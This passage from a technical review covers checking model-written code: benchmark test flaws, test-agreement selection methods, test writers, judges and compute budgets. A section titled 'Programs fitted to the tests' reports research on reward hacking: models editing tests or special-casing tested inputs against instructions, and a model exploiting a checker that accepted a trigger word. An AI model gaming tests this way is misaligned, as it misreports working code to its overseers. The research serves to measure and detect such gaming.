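Stroebl and colleagues consider rejecting correct answers less serious than accepting wrong ones, since a system can keep sampling until a correct answer passes. They were unsure whether any check in practice rejects every correct answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case that comes close. The task is to make a tool in the pylint project read Python's type annotations. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless it happens to use that name.

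OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, and checked for features missing from the task description in another 18.8%. For example, one SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

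The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. Those 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share may be higher because nobody audited 362 of the tasks. Epoch AI had earlier put the share at 5% to 10%.

Models nevertheless pass many of these tests. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, failing only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed ones. This may be because models saw the original fixes in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning referred to the Django version that introduced it. Some of the flaws may also have been less serious than the reviewers thought.

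OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable. This category is narrower than OpenAI's, which also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

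OpenAI's two groups of reviewers disagreed most about lenient tests. The agents named them as the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Both figures may be too low, because a wrong patch that passes looks like a success and doesn't give an auditor the visible failure that a rejected correct patch does. The audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that o3 often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding lenient tests.

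### Patches that pass but would not be merged

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) checks directly for lenient grading. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

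Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower than with automatic grading.

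The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, but they also objected to poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejections don't show that half of the passing patches were wrong. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, was in code quality. The models also had only one attempt, while human contributors normally revise a patch after a review. METR expects that better instructions and feedback could remove many of the objections.

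Code quality and correctness may be related. When Stroebl and colleagues told models to follow rules on naming, line length and comments, programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones broke the rules more often than correct programs did. A learned verifier might use such signs to choose among passing programs, but only if they distinguish correct from incorrect programs for the same task. The difference may instead be between tasks, because programs that wrongly pass come disproportionately from hard tasks, where models may write untidier code in general.

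METR found much less evidence of over-strict tests than OpenAI did. The maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches from 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR's standard is also more demanding, since a patch that works but is badly written would not count as wrongly rejected. Many of its patches also came from models weaker than o3, and weaker models fail more often for reasons other than over-strict tests.

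A verifier trained on test results is unlikely to identify passing patches that maintainers would reject, because every passing patch is labeled correct in its training data. Maintainers' decisions could serve as labels instead, but they are noisy and slow to collect.

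## Tests written by models and programs fitted to the tests

Most programming tasks outside benchmarks come without a good set of tests. A language model can write some, as R2E-Gym's test-writing agent does for software repairs, but when a program fails one of these tests, the program, the test, or both may be wrong.

### Choosing by agreement

CodeT, a method from 2022, chooses a program based on agreement between programs and tests. In *CODET*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had one model write both without showing it the examples in the task description. The system runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass, and the system returns a program from the highest-scoring group.

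The table shows the paper's example, where the task is to return the square of a number `a`. Each test is an input with its expected output.

| Program | 1 → 1 | 2 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 | 3 → 6 | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a**2` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| `a*a` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| `a*2` | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 × 4 = 4 |
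| `a` | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The last two tests are wrong because their expected outputs are double the number instead of its square. Counting passes alone would select `a*2`, which passes four tests. CodeT selects a correct program because two programs behave the same way. The idea is that wrong programs seldom agree by chance, because there are many ways to be wrong.

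With 100 programs per problem from OpenAI's code-davinci-002, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92.1% of problems. Weaker generators did better with tests from a stronger model. InCoder, a small model, scored 34.4% on MBPP when CodeT used InCoder's own tests and 50.3% when it used tests from code-davinci-002.

The method fails when the programs and the tests reflect the same misreading of the problem. If the generator had written `a*2` twice, that group would have scored 2 × 4 = 8 and won. A similar failure occurred on a HumanEval problem about sorting a list, where the order depends on whether "sum(first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. Three programs correctly added the first and last values and passed 158 tests, while four others added up the whole list and passed 138. The wrong group wins with a score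 of 4 × 138 = 552, against 3 × 158 = 474 for the correct one. In practice, CodeT reduces the influence of group size by using its square root, but the wrong group still wins by 276 to 274.

With an older Codex model, CodeT ranked a wrong group of programs first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though the pool contained a correct program. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute about 80% of these failures to the model misunderstanding the task.

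Sampling more programs does not fix this, for the same reason that it doesn't fix majority voting. Suppose that 20% of programs are correct and pass 30 tests, while 25% share a misreading and pass 26. Multiplying each group's share by the number of tests it passes gives the correct group a score of 6 and the misreading 6.5. The correct group might score higher in a small pool by luck, but the misreading will almost always score higher in a very large one.

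### Treating programs and tests as uncertain

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, replace CodeT's rule with a calculation based on Bayes' rule. Their model has four unknown rates:

- the probability that a program is correct
- the probability that a test is correct
- the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test
- the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test

A correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Each group therefore amounts to a hypothesis, namely that its programs and the tests they pass are correct and that all the others are wrong. Since nobody knows the four rates, the method averages over their possible values. With N programs and M tests, the group's score is

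B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) × B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β) × B(nₓ + α, N − nₓ + 1) × B(n_y + α, M − n_y + 1).

B is the beta function. The group has nₓ programs, which pass n_y tests. If the hypothesis is true, wrong programs have m₁ results on correct tests, of which n₁ are passes, and m₀ results on wrong tests, of which n₀ are passes. A large β expresses the belief that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, and a large α favours groups with many programs and tests.

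For the squaring group in the table, nₓ = 2, n_y = 3, n₁ = 4 out of 6 and n₀ = 2 out of 4. With α = β = 10, its score is about 145 times that of the doubling group, a much larger margin than CodeT's 6 to 4. But if the generator writes `a*2` twice, the doubling group scores about four times as high as the squaring group, so the more careful calculation makes the same mistake as CodeT.

This follows from the belief that β expresses. Chen, Hong and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass wrong tests on HumanEval and found the rate was close to zero for most problems. They acknowledge that the rate may rise when the model misreads a task, because the wrong tests may then check for exactly what the wrong programs do.

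They also prove that, if the model's assumptions hold, a simpler rule, choosing the program that passes the most tests, becomes almost certain to succeed as the number of correct tests grows. But as the number of wrong programs grows, the rule becomes almost certain to fail, because one of them will eventually pass enough tests by luck.

The following results are for hard problems, on which some, but fewer than half, of the programs were correct. The last column uses one of three settings for α and β that the researchers report.

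| Tasks and generator | Random | Most tests passed | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 13.0% | 11.1% | 31.4% | 40.0% |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 24.7% | 33.7% | 30.6% | 31.3% |
| MBPP, Codex | 23.9% | 46.4% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| APPS competition problems, Codex | 7.0% | 16.2% | 16.0% | 24.0% |

B4 usually does best, but counting passed tests works better for DeepSeek-Coder. On hard problems, B4 improves on CodeT by an average of 10% to 12% in relative terms.

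A more exact calculation doesn't seem to help further. B4 scores each group as if all its programs were correct. In *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, Cai (2026) used the same model to calculate the exact probability that each program is correct. With B4's default settings, using these probabilities changed none of the choices in 2,421 comparisons, or in another 4,035 that used data from a different source. Any improvement therefore has to come from better starting beliefs or better tests.

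### Training a small model to write tests

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a test writer with only 0.6 billion parameters. During training, the model writes tests for a program already known to be correct. Its reward depends on what happens when the tests run:

- −2 if they crash
- D − 2 if an expected output is wrong
- r(1 + D) if the program passes

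D is between 0 and 1 and is higher for code that is hard to read and maintain. The value r depends on *branch coverage*, the share c of the program's alternative paths that the tests run:

r = (e^(αc) − 1)/(e^α − 1).

The parameter α controls how steeply the reward rises. With α = 3, covering half the branches gives a reward of 0.18 and covering all of them gives 1, so training strongly rewards the model for covering the last few.

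The table gives the accuracy of the program that passes the most generated tests. CodeRM-8B is an earlier test writer with 8 billion parameters.

| Tasks and generator | Random | CodeT | CodeRM-8B | CVeDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Llama3-8B | 53.4% | 65.2% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| MBPP+, GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 73.3% | 75.2% | 76.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini | 34.9% | 35.1% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

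CVeDRL beat CodeRM-8B in all twelve combinations of tasks and generator, but by at most 1.75 points. The advantage is mainly in size and speed, with average latency falling from 1.78 to 0.66 seconds. (The paper's claim of a more than 20-fold gain in efficiency counts tokens per second *per parameter*, which favours a small model.)

The tests improved far more than the selection did. On HumanEval+, 86% of CVeDRL's tests passed, compared with 33% of CodeRM-8B's. Selection probably improved less because CVeDRL's reward doesn't depend on whether wrong programs fail. As in R2E-Gym, a test helps selection only if correct and wrong programs get different results. Shi and colleagues list the tests' weak ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones as a limitation, and suggest using deliberately altered programs in future work.

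### Programs fitted to the tests

Wrong programs sometimes pass by accident, but a generator can also fit a program to tests it has seen. µCode's error message gives the generator the failed test's input and expected output. If the pile-splitting test uses n = 7 and expects 3, a program that always returns 3 will pass. That test can't distinguish it from a correct program, but a learned verifier could easily detect that the code ignores its input.

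In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass tests by violating the task description. They altered the tests for LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench tasks so that no program could both follow the description and pass. They told the models to follow the description, so every pass meant that a model had broken its instructions. Some models changed the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from the rest.

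GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one false expected result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one false result. These figures show what models do when an honest attempt keeps failing, which can also happen in a search loop when the task is hard or the tests are too strict. They are not the rates for ordinary tasks, where a model can also pass by solving the problem.

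Repeated feedback made the problem somewhat worse. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their average pass rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. In the formulas for the search loop, this would appear as a higher false-pass rate in later turns.

Instructions had a large but uneven effect. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, a strict instruction to stop and report flawed tests lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%, while o3 still passed 33%. On SWE-bench, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model end the task and ask for human help, which µCode's loop does not allow, lowered GPT-5's rate further, to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

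Zhong and colleagues also had language models look for this behaviour in records of successful attempts. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. A verifier that reads the code can therefore help, though less reliably in large projects.

Newer models still do this. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's rate on a set of impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% when it was told not to do this. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 45.0% and 37.5%. These percentages are not comparable with GPT-5's because the problems differ from those in ImpossibleBench.

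Fitting programs to tests may be part of a broader habit. The 2026 study *why do models task game* found that models that cheat more often on agent tasks also more often make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The correlation could also have another cause, such as differences in developers' priorities.

### Training on unreliable checks

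Reinforcement learning on test results changes the generator itself, so errors in the tests can affect everything it writes later, whereas feedback affects only a single search.

Let t and f again be the rates at which a check accepts correct and wrong programs, and suppose that its errors are otherwise random. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, a correct program earns t − f more than a wrong one on average. In theory, the speed of learning is proportional to t − f, so learning stops when the difference is zero and goes in the wrong direction when it is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that experiments on code broadly agree with this theory, although false passes did more damage than false failures for the same t − f.

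Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and deliberately introduced errors into the test results. Training compared a group of programs for each task, and an error reversed every test result in the group. With errors in up to 20% of groups, the final score was within one point of the score from training without errors. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped sharply. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

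The structure of the errors helps explain the tolerance. Let A be the normal training signal, which measures how much better each program did than the others in its group. Reversing all the results turns A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.3, the signal is 40% as strong but still points in the right direction. In the experiments, reversing the results of individual programs did more harm than errors affecting whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the best scores were 0.864 for individual errors and 0.891 for group errors, compared with 0.900 without errors, though some of these averages come from only two runs.

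Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a task came up, but the errors in real tests stay the same, so a generator can learn to exploit them. When language models predicted the test results instead of running the tests, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from one run, and the two models differed in both the rate and the kind of errors they made.

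Errors that the generator can consistently trigger are the most dangerous. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. The model trained with this checker was right only 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% after training with a reliable checker. When including the word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to do it.

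Incomplete tests don't always lead to this result. In another study in the survey, weak MBPP tests raised the training score by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.2 points. False passes did not become more common over 800 training steps, so the generator does not seem to have learned to produce them.

Reliable checks can limit the damage, but sometimes they have to be frequent. In the arithmetic experiment, using a reliable checker at every tenth step was enough when the error had only stalled learning. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trick. The survey's evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a generator used a Qwen model.

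Model-written tests can contain systematic errors, even if unintentional. If a model misinterprets the task when writing tests, programs that make the same mistake will pass its tests every time. Faulty tests are also common. One audit in the survey found that 61.9% of the tests language models wrote for software repairs rejected a correct fix.

### Tests that are harder to fit

Hiding the tests from the generator is the most direct protection. In ImpossibleBench, hidden tests reduced passes on the impossible tasks to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer learn from the tests. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them restored most of the lost performance, but it did not stop them from writing special cases.

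Splitting the tests into public and private sets, as µCode does, is a practical compromise as long as failures on the private tests are never fed back to the generator.

*Property-based tests* run a program on many generated inputs and check that every output follows a given rule. The pile-splitting specification, 2r ≤ n < 2r + 2 for a whole-number result r, is one such rule. A program that always returns 3 fails on nearly every n. `int(n/2)` passes if the inputs only go up to a million, so the range of inputs matters as much as their number.

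*Differential tests* run two programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. One program is a reference, such as the old version of a system or a slow but simple solution. As with AlphaCode 2's generated inputs, nobody has to write down the expected answers. But the reference has to be correct, and a new feature may not have one.

In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends both methods, along with end-to-end tests that run the whole application as a user would. Anthropic's Claude Code team makes a coding agent, and Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. Osmani suggests checking properties, for example that decoding an encoded file returns the original, that an account balance never becomes negative, and that repeating an operation has no further effect. He thinks generated inputs help because they don't share the bias of the agent that wrote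 the code.

This is the developer's own account of its practice, not an independent test. Osmani reports a gain of up to 10 points from having a separate grader check Claude's work. The company measured that gain in internal tests on generating structured files, so it provides little evidence of how well property-based or differential tests work.

### How well agents test their own work

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (August 2026), Dan Luu asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for the Zstd compression format from its published specification. He used 26 versions of the prompt, most of which named a testing method or tool, and ran each 80 times at two levels of effort. At the two levels, 63% and 77% of the programs passed all the hidden tests used to judge them.

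Almost no method did better than giving the agents no instructions about testing. The agents used the methods superficially. When Luu asked for property-based tests, for example, they checked trivial properties or generated random data that the program rejected immediately. For a feature that uses four streams of data, they wrote a test with four identical streams, which would pass even if the program mixed them up. Agents at the higher effort level usually got their own tests to pass, so passing was weak evidence that a program was correct.

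Luu repeated the experiment with a newer model in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* and got very different results. At the lower effort level, over 99% of GPT-6 Astra's programs passed all the hidden tests, at about $1 each instead of $3.50. Its random testing was more structured, reached more of the code and found real bugs. But because nearly every program was correct, the task could no longer be used to measure how much the better testing contributed.

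Luu therefore tried a much harder task, based on the document converter Pandoc. After about 14 rounds of work, no version of the prompt had produced a program that passed every test. This time, many testing methods did better than no testing instruction, though writing small tests before the code again did worse. Each prompt had only 25 runs, and Luu warns that the runs without a testing instruction may have been unlucky.

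## Dividing a computing budget among samples, scores and tests

A system with a fixed computing budget can use it to sample more programs, do more scoring or run more tests. A stricter acceptance threshold also uses more computation, because the system has to sample more programs to find one it accepts. The best division depends on how much computation each step takes and how often it makes mistakes.

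### What each step costs

Orlanski and colleagues calculated costs from their CodeContests speeds, using January 2026 cloud prices. Running the full test suite on 100,000 programs cost about $28, because it took a 64-core machine more than nine hours. Ten tests followed by majority voting cost $0.69. A few tests followed by the learned verifier cost $1.3 to $2.4, depending mainly on the price of a graphics processor, which was $3.00 an hour at Amazon and $5.78 at Google.

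With 64 candidates per problem, 100,000 programs cover about 1,560 problems. At the accuracies given earlier, adding the verifier to ten tests solves about 15 more of these problems for an extra $0.60 to $1.70, or 4 to 12 cents each. The full suite solves another 41, at a little over 60 cents each. If a full suite is available, it is worth running for anyone who values a correct program at more than a dollar.

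It may also be cheaper to run ten tests first, then run the full suite only on the programs that pass. Ten tests remove about 93% of the generated code, so running the full suite on the remaining 7% would cost about $2 if those programs take an average time to run. The total would be about $2.70, close to the price of using the verifier, with nearly the accuracy of the full suite. Orlanski and colleagues suggest this method but did not test it.

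A learned verifier is most useful when running code takes a lot of compute, for example because each run needs its own container, or when many candidates pass every available test. It is a poor use of compute when tests are quick to run and the generator often repeats its correct answers. On HumanEval, adding the verifier to ten tests reduced speed from 651 programs per second to 73 and lowered accuracy.

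A smaller verifier saves little time once tests have filtered the programs. Without a filter, a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters was 2.3 times as fast as one with 1.5 billion on CodeContests. After filtering with ten tests, it was only 11% faster, because few programs were left to score.

In real software projects, much of the work of testing comes before the first run. Someone has to build an environment with the right versions of other software, find the relevant tests, and write scripts to run them and read the results. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this setup with a verifier that uses agents to read the project's code without running it. A repair agent trained on the verifier's scores reached 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for one trained on real test results.

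The verifier saved no running time, however, and was the slowest of the three checking methods that Zeng and colleagues compared. A repair attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and checking it took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the method. When attempts take this long, skipping a test run to save computing time makes little sense. Like the SWE-World verifier, this one also needs a reference fix, so it would have to be changed before it could choose among patches for an open bug.

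### Which candidates to test

If a test run is expensive, the verifier's score can help decide which candidates deserve one. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, derive the cheapest rule for finding a program that passes. Let h be the probability that a candidate with a given score passes. The system should test the candidate if h is above a threshold τ, which solves

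(cost of a test run) × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × (cost of a sample and its score).

The expected total compute is then the compute for one test run divided by τ. A pass saves the compute that the rest of the search would have used, so a test is worth running when h times that saving exceeds the compute for the test. The two are equal when h equals the threshold τ.

Suppose that generating and scoring a sample takes 1 unit of compute in total and a test run takes 10. One candidate in five has a high score and a 50% chance of passing, and the rest have a 5% chance. The threshold for testing is then a 1/3 chance of passing, so the system tests only the high-scoring candidates and uses 30 units on average to find a program that passes. Testing every candidate would use about 79. If a test run takes only 0.1 units, the threshold falls to 1.3%, and testing every candidate uses 7.9 units on average,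 compared with 10.2 for testing only the high-scoring ones.

In practice, these probabilities are unknown in advance, so Dughmi and colleagues propose searching in rounds. Each round draws more samples than the last, adds them to the untested ones from earlier rounds, and tests the highest-scoring candidates until one passes. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, the expected computation is at most 154 times the optimum. This bound is far too loose to predict actual computing use, but it holds for both easy and hard tasks.

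The method did much better in practice. On 83 LiveCodeBench problems, with one test run counted as ten samples, the adaptive search used about a fifth of the computation required by the smallest fixed budget of samples and tests that solved every problem. A fixed split that used the same average amount of computation as the adaptive search succeeded in 88% of trials. The experiment left out problems that the generator never solved, on which the search would continue forever without a limit on computation.

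A verifier can also replace some test runs. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rejects low scores, accepts high ones and sends only the middle range to a more resource-intensive check. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a test run, 20 to returning a wrong program and 4 to discarding a correct one. If the score W is a calibrated probability of correctness, the expected loss is 20(1 − W) for accepting without a test and 4W for rejecting. The policy with the lowest expected loss accepts above 0.95, rejects below 0.25 and runs the tests in between.

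Calibrated scores don't reduce the number of test runs unless they are also *sharp*, meaning often close to 0 or 1. If every program scores 0.6 and 60% of them are correct, the scores are calibrated, but every program still needs a test. On small Sudoku puzzles, where the system checked one proposed digit at a time, the two-threshold policy solved 43.1% of puzzles with 2.87 resource-intensive checks per puzzle. Checking every step solved 44.2% with 5.32 checks per puzzle. On the hardest MATH problems, the scores were less sharp, and reducing the checks from 2.8 to 2 per problem lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 60%.

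The policy also sends a few randomly chosen high- and low-scoring answers to the compute-intensive check. Without these audits, a system whose acceptance threshold was too low would never detect the mistakes that should make it raise the threshold.

### Planning from a pilot

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, uses a trial on a small set of tasks to choose a whole configuration: which generators to use, how many samples to draw, how many times to call a judge, and where to set the threshold. It works in four steps:

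1. Sample programs for some representative tasks, typically 8 to 64 per task, and record whether each is correct and what the verifier made of it.
2. Estimate how difficulty varies across tasks, how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates, and how strongly its errors repeat. If there are several generators, also estimate how often they fail on the same tasks.
3. For each configuration that fits the budget, predict the success rate with the formulas for choosing a random accepted candidate or the highest-scoring one.
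4. Use the configuration with the highest prediction.

The third step accounts for the fact that compute used for one purpose is unavailable for another. Suppose that a sample and a judge call each use one unit of a 64-unit budget. The budget covers 32 candidates with one judge call each, but only six with nine calls each.

Iyengar ran the pilot on half of the tasks in each benchmark and measured the result on the other half. *Regret* is how many percentage points the chosen configuration fell short of the best one in hindsight. SPLIT's regret was between 0.02 and 0.8 points, while every fixed rule had a regret of at least 2.5 points in some setting.

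| Decision | SPLIT | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Generators and samples, MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | strongest model: 12.35 |
| Generators and samples, CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | strongest model: 0.94 |
| Judge calls, MATH-500 | 0.06 | one call: 0.10; nine calls: 1.69 |
| Judge calls, GPQA | 0.02 | one call: 2.58; nine calls: 3.84 |
| Threshold, SWE-bench Verified | 0.33 | always 0.5: 2.62; no verifier: 3.58 |

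The 12-point loss on MATH makes the rule of using the strongest model look worse than it is, because the smallest budgets did not cover even one sample from that model and the rule produced no answer. A person would have used a model that needs less compute. On CodeContests, the difference between this rule and SPLIT was too small to distinguish from chance.

SPLIT's low regret also depends on which version is used. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every task had a regret of 2.36 points. Using the pilot data to choose between that version and one with separate rates for each task reduced the regret to 0.56 points.

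The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are inaccurate, because it only has to rank the configurations. If it predicts 40% and 45% where the true rates are 30% and 35%, it still picks the better one. On CodeContests with real tests, its largest forecasting error averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget, while its regret averaged 0.2 to 1.2 points.

A simple curve (a power law) fitted to the pilot results sometimes predicts the success rate itself better than SPLIT does. When the system returned the highest-scoring of several SWE-bench patches, the curve's predictions were off by 1.6 points on average and SPLIT's by 3.3. The curve was also slightly better for coverage, with an average error of 2.6 points against SPLIT's 3.3. SPLIT was much better when the system accepted patches above a threshold, with an average error of 2.7 points against the curve's 6.7, because a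 curve fitted to early growth tends to miss the later plateau.

The pilot also uses part of the computing budget. Thirty-two samples on each of 70 CodeContests tasks come to 2,240 programs per generator, all needing reliable labels. The pilot is worthwhile only if the system will handle many more tasks of the same kind, and it must use the same generators as the final system. When Iyengar forecast the combined coverage of 175 repair systems from a few of the oldest, every method's forecast was far too low.

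### A threshold with only one attempt

With a single patch on SWE-bench Verified, a threshold of 0.5 lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1%, so it rejected about 23% of the correct patches.

Further attempts change this, because rejecting a wrong patch allows another to be returned instead. SPLIT used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one from four attempts onwards. Returning the highest-scoring patch avoids the problem because it always returns something. With two or more attempts, this method beat every fixed threshold that Iyengar tried.

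In these results, an empty answer counts as no better than a wrong one. If a wrong patch does real damage, filtering a single attempt may still be the better choice despite the lower success rate.

### Asking more judges

Iyengar compared a single judge call with the majority vote of nine on two benchmarks. On GPQA, using nine calls raised success by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. On MATH-500, the change was between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

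A majority vote over repeated calls returns the more common verdict on an answer more often than a single call does, whether or not that verdict is right. If each call has a 25% chance of accepting a wrong answer, the majority of nine calls accepts it only 5% of the time, but if each call has a 75% chance, the majority accepts it 95% of the time. More calls therefore made the error more likely for the third of wrong MATH-500 answers that at least six of the eight judges accepted.

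The gains on GPQA come from comparisons with equal numbers of candidates, which don't count the compute used by the extra calls. A budget of 16 covers eight candidates with one call each, but only one candidate with nine calls. This is why always making nine calls had higher regret than always making one, even on GPQA.

Judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes contain about as much information as

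k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, that is 2.2. Five judges already give 2.0, and no number of judges with this correlation could give more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

The errors of more accurate judges can be even more correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models from different companies chose the better of two answers about 92% of the time. Their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the same formula, their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

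The effective number of votes measures the judges' independence, not their accuracy. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones gave 3.8 effective votes, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. These correlations come from judging pairs of sentences and choosing between two answers, so they may differ for code. Still, after two or three judges, running a test is probably a better use of compute than adding another judge, because it provides a different kind of evidence.

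### Stopping at the first accepted program

A system that returns a random accepted program can stop sampling at the first acceptance and save the rest of its budget, because more samples don't improve its chances of returning a correct one. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, using the measured accuracy of the generators and public tests. The last column is for a version that spent the saved budget on unsolved tasks and chose a generator separately for each sample.

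| Budget per task | Success, full budget | Success, early stopping | Budget used with early stopping | Success, savings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.90% | 2.82% | 95% | 3.16% |
| 16 | 7.14% | 6.90% | 93% | 7.82% |
| 64 | 11.04% | 10.91% | 85% | 11.61% |
| 256 | 15.31% | 15.21% | 75% | 16.03% |

Early stopping achieved almost the same success with 5% to 25% less computation. Pooling the savings added 0.56 points on average, or 0.37 without the fresh choice of generator, a difference that could be chance. The savings were small because most of these tasks used their whole budget without any program being accepted. They would be much larger on easier tasks. For example, if each sample has a 50% chance of acceptance, the first acceptance takes two samples on average, however large the budget.

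Stopping early leaves a learned verifier with only one passing program to choose from. This loses little when the tests are strict, but when they are weak, finding a second or third passing program may be worth the extra computation. Pooling also shifts computation towards hard tasks, where a larger share of the passing programs is wrong. This did little harm in the simulation because the CodeContests public tests rarely accepted wrong programs, but weaker tests could cancel the half-point gain.
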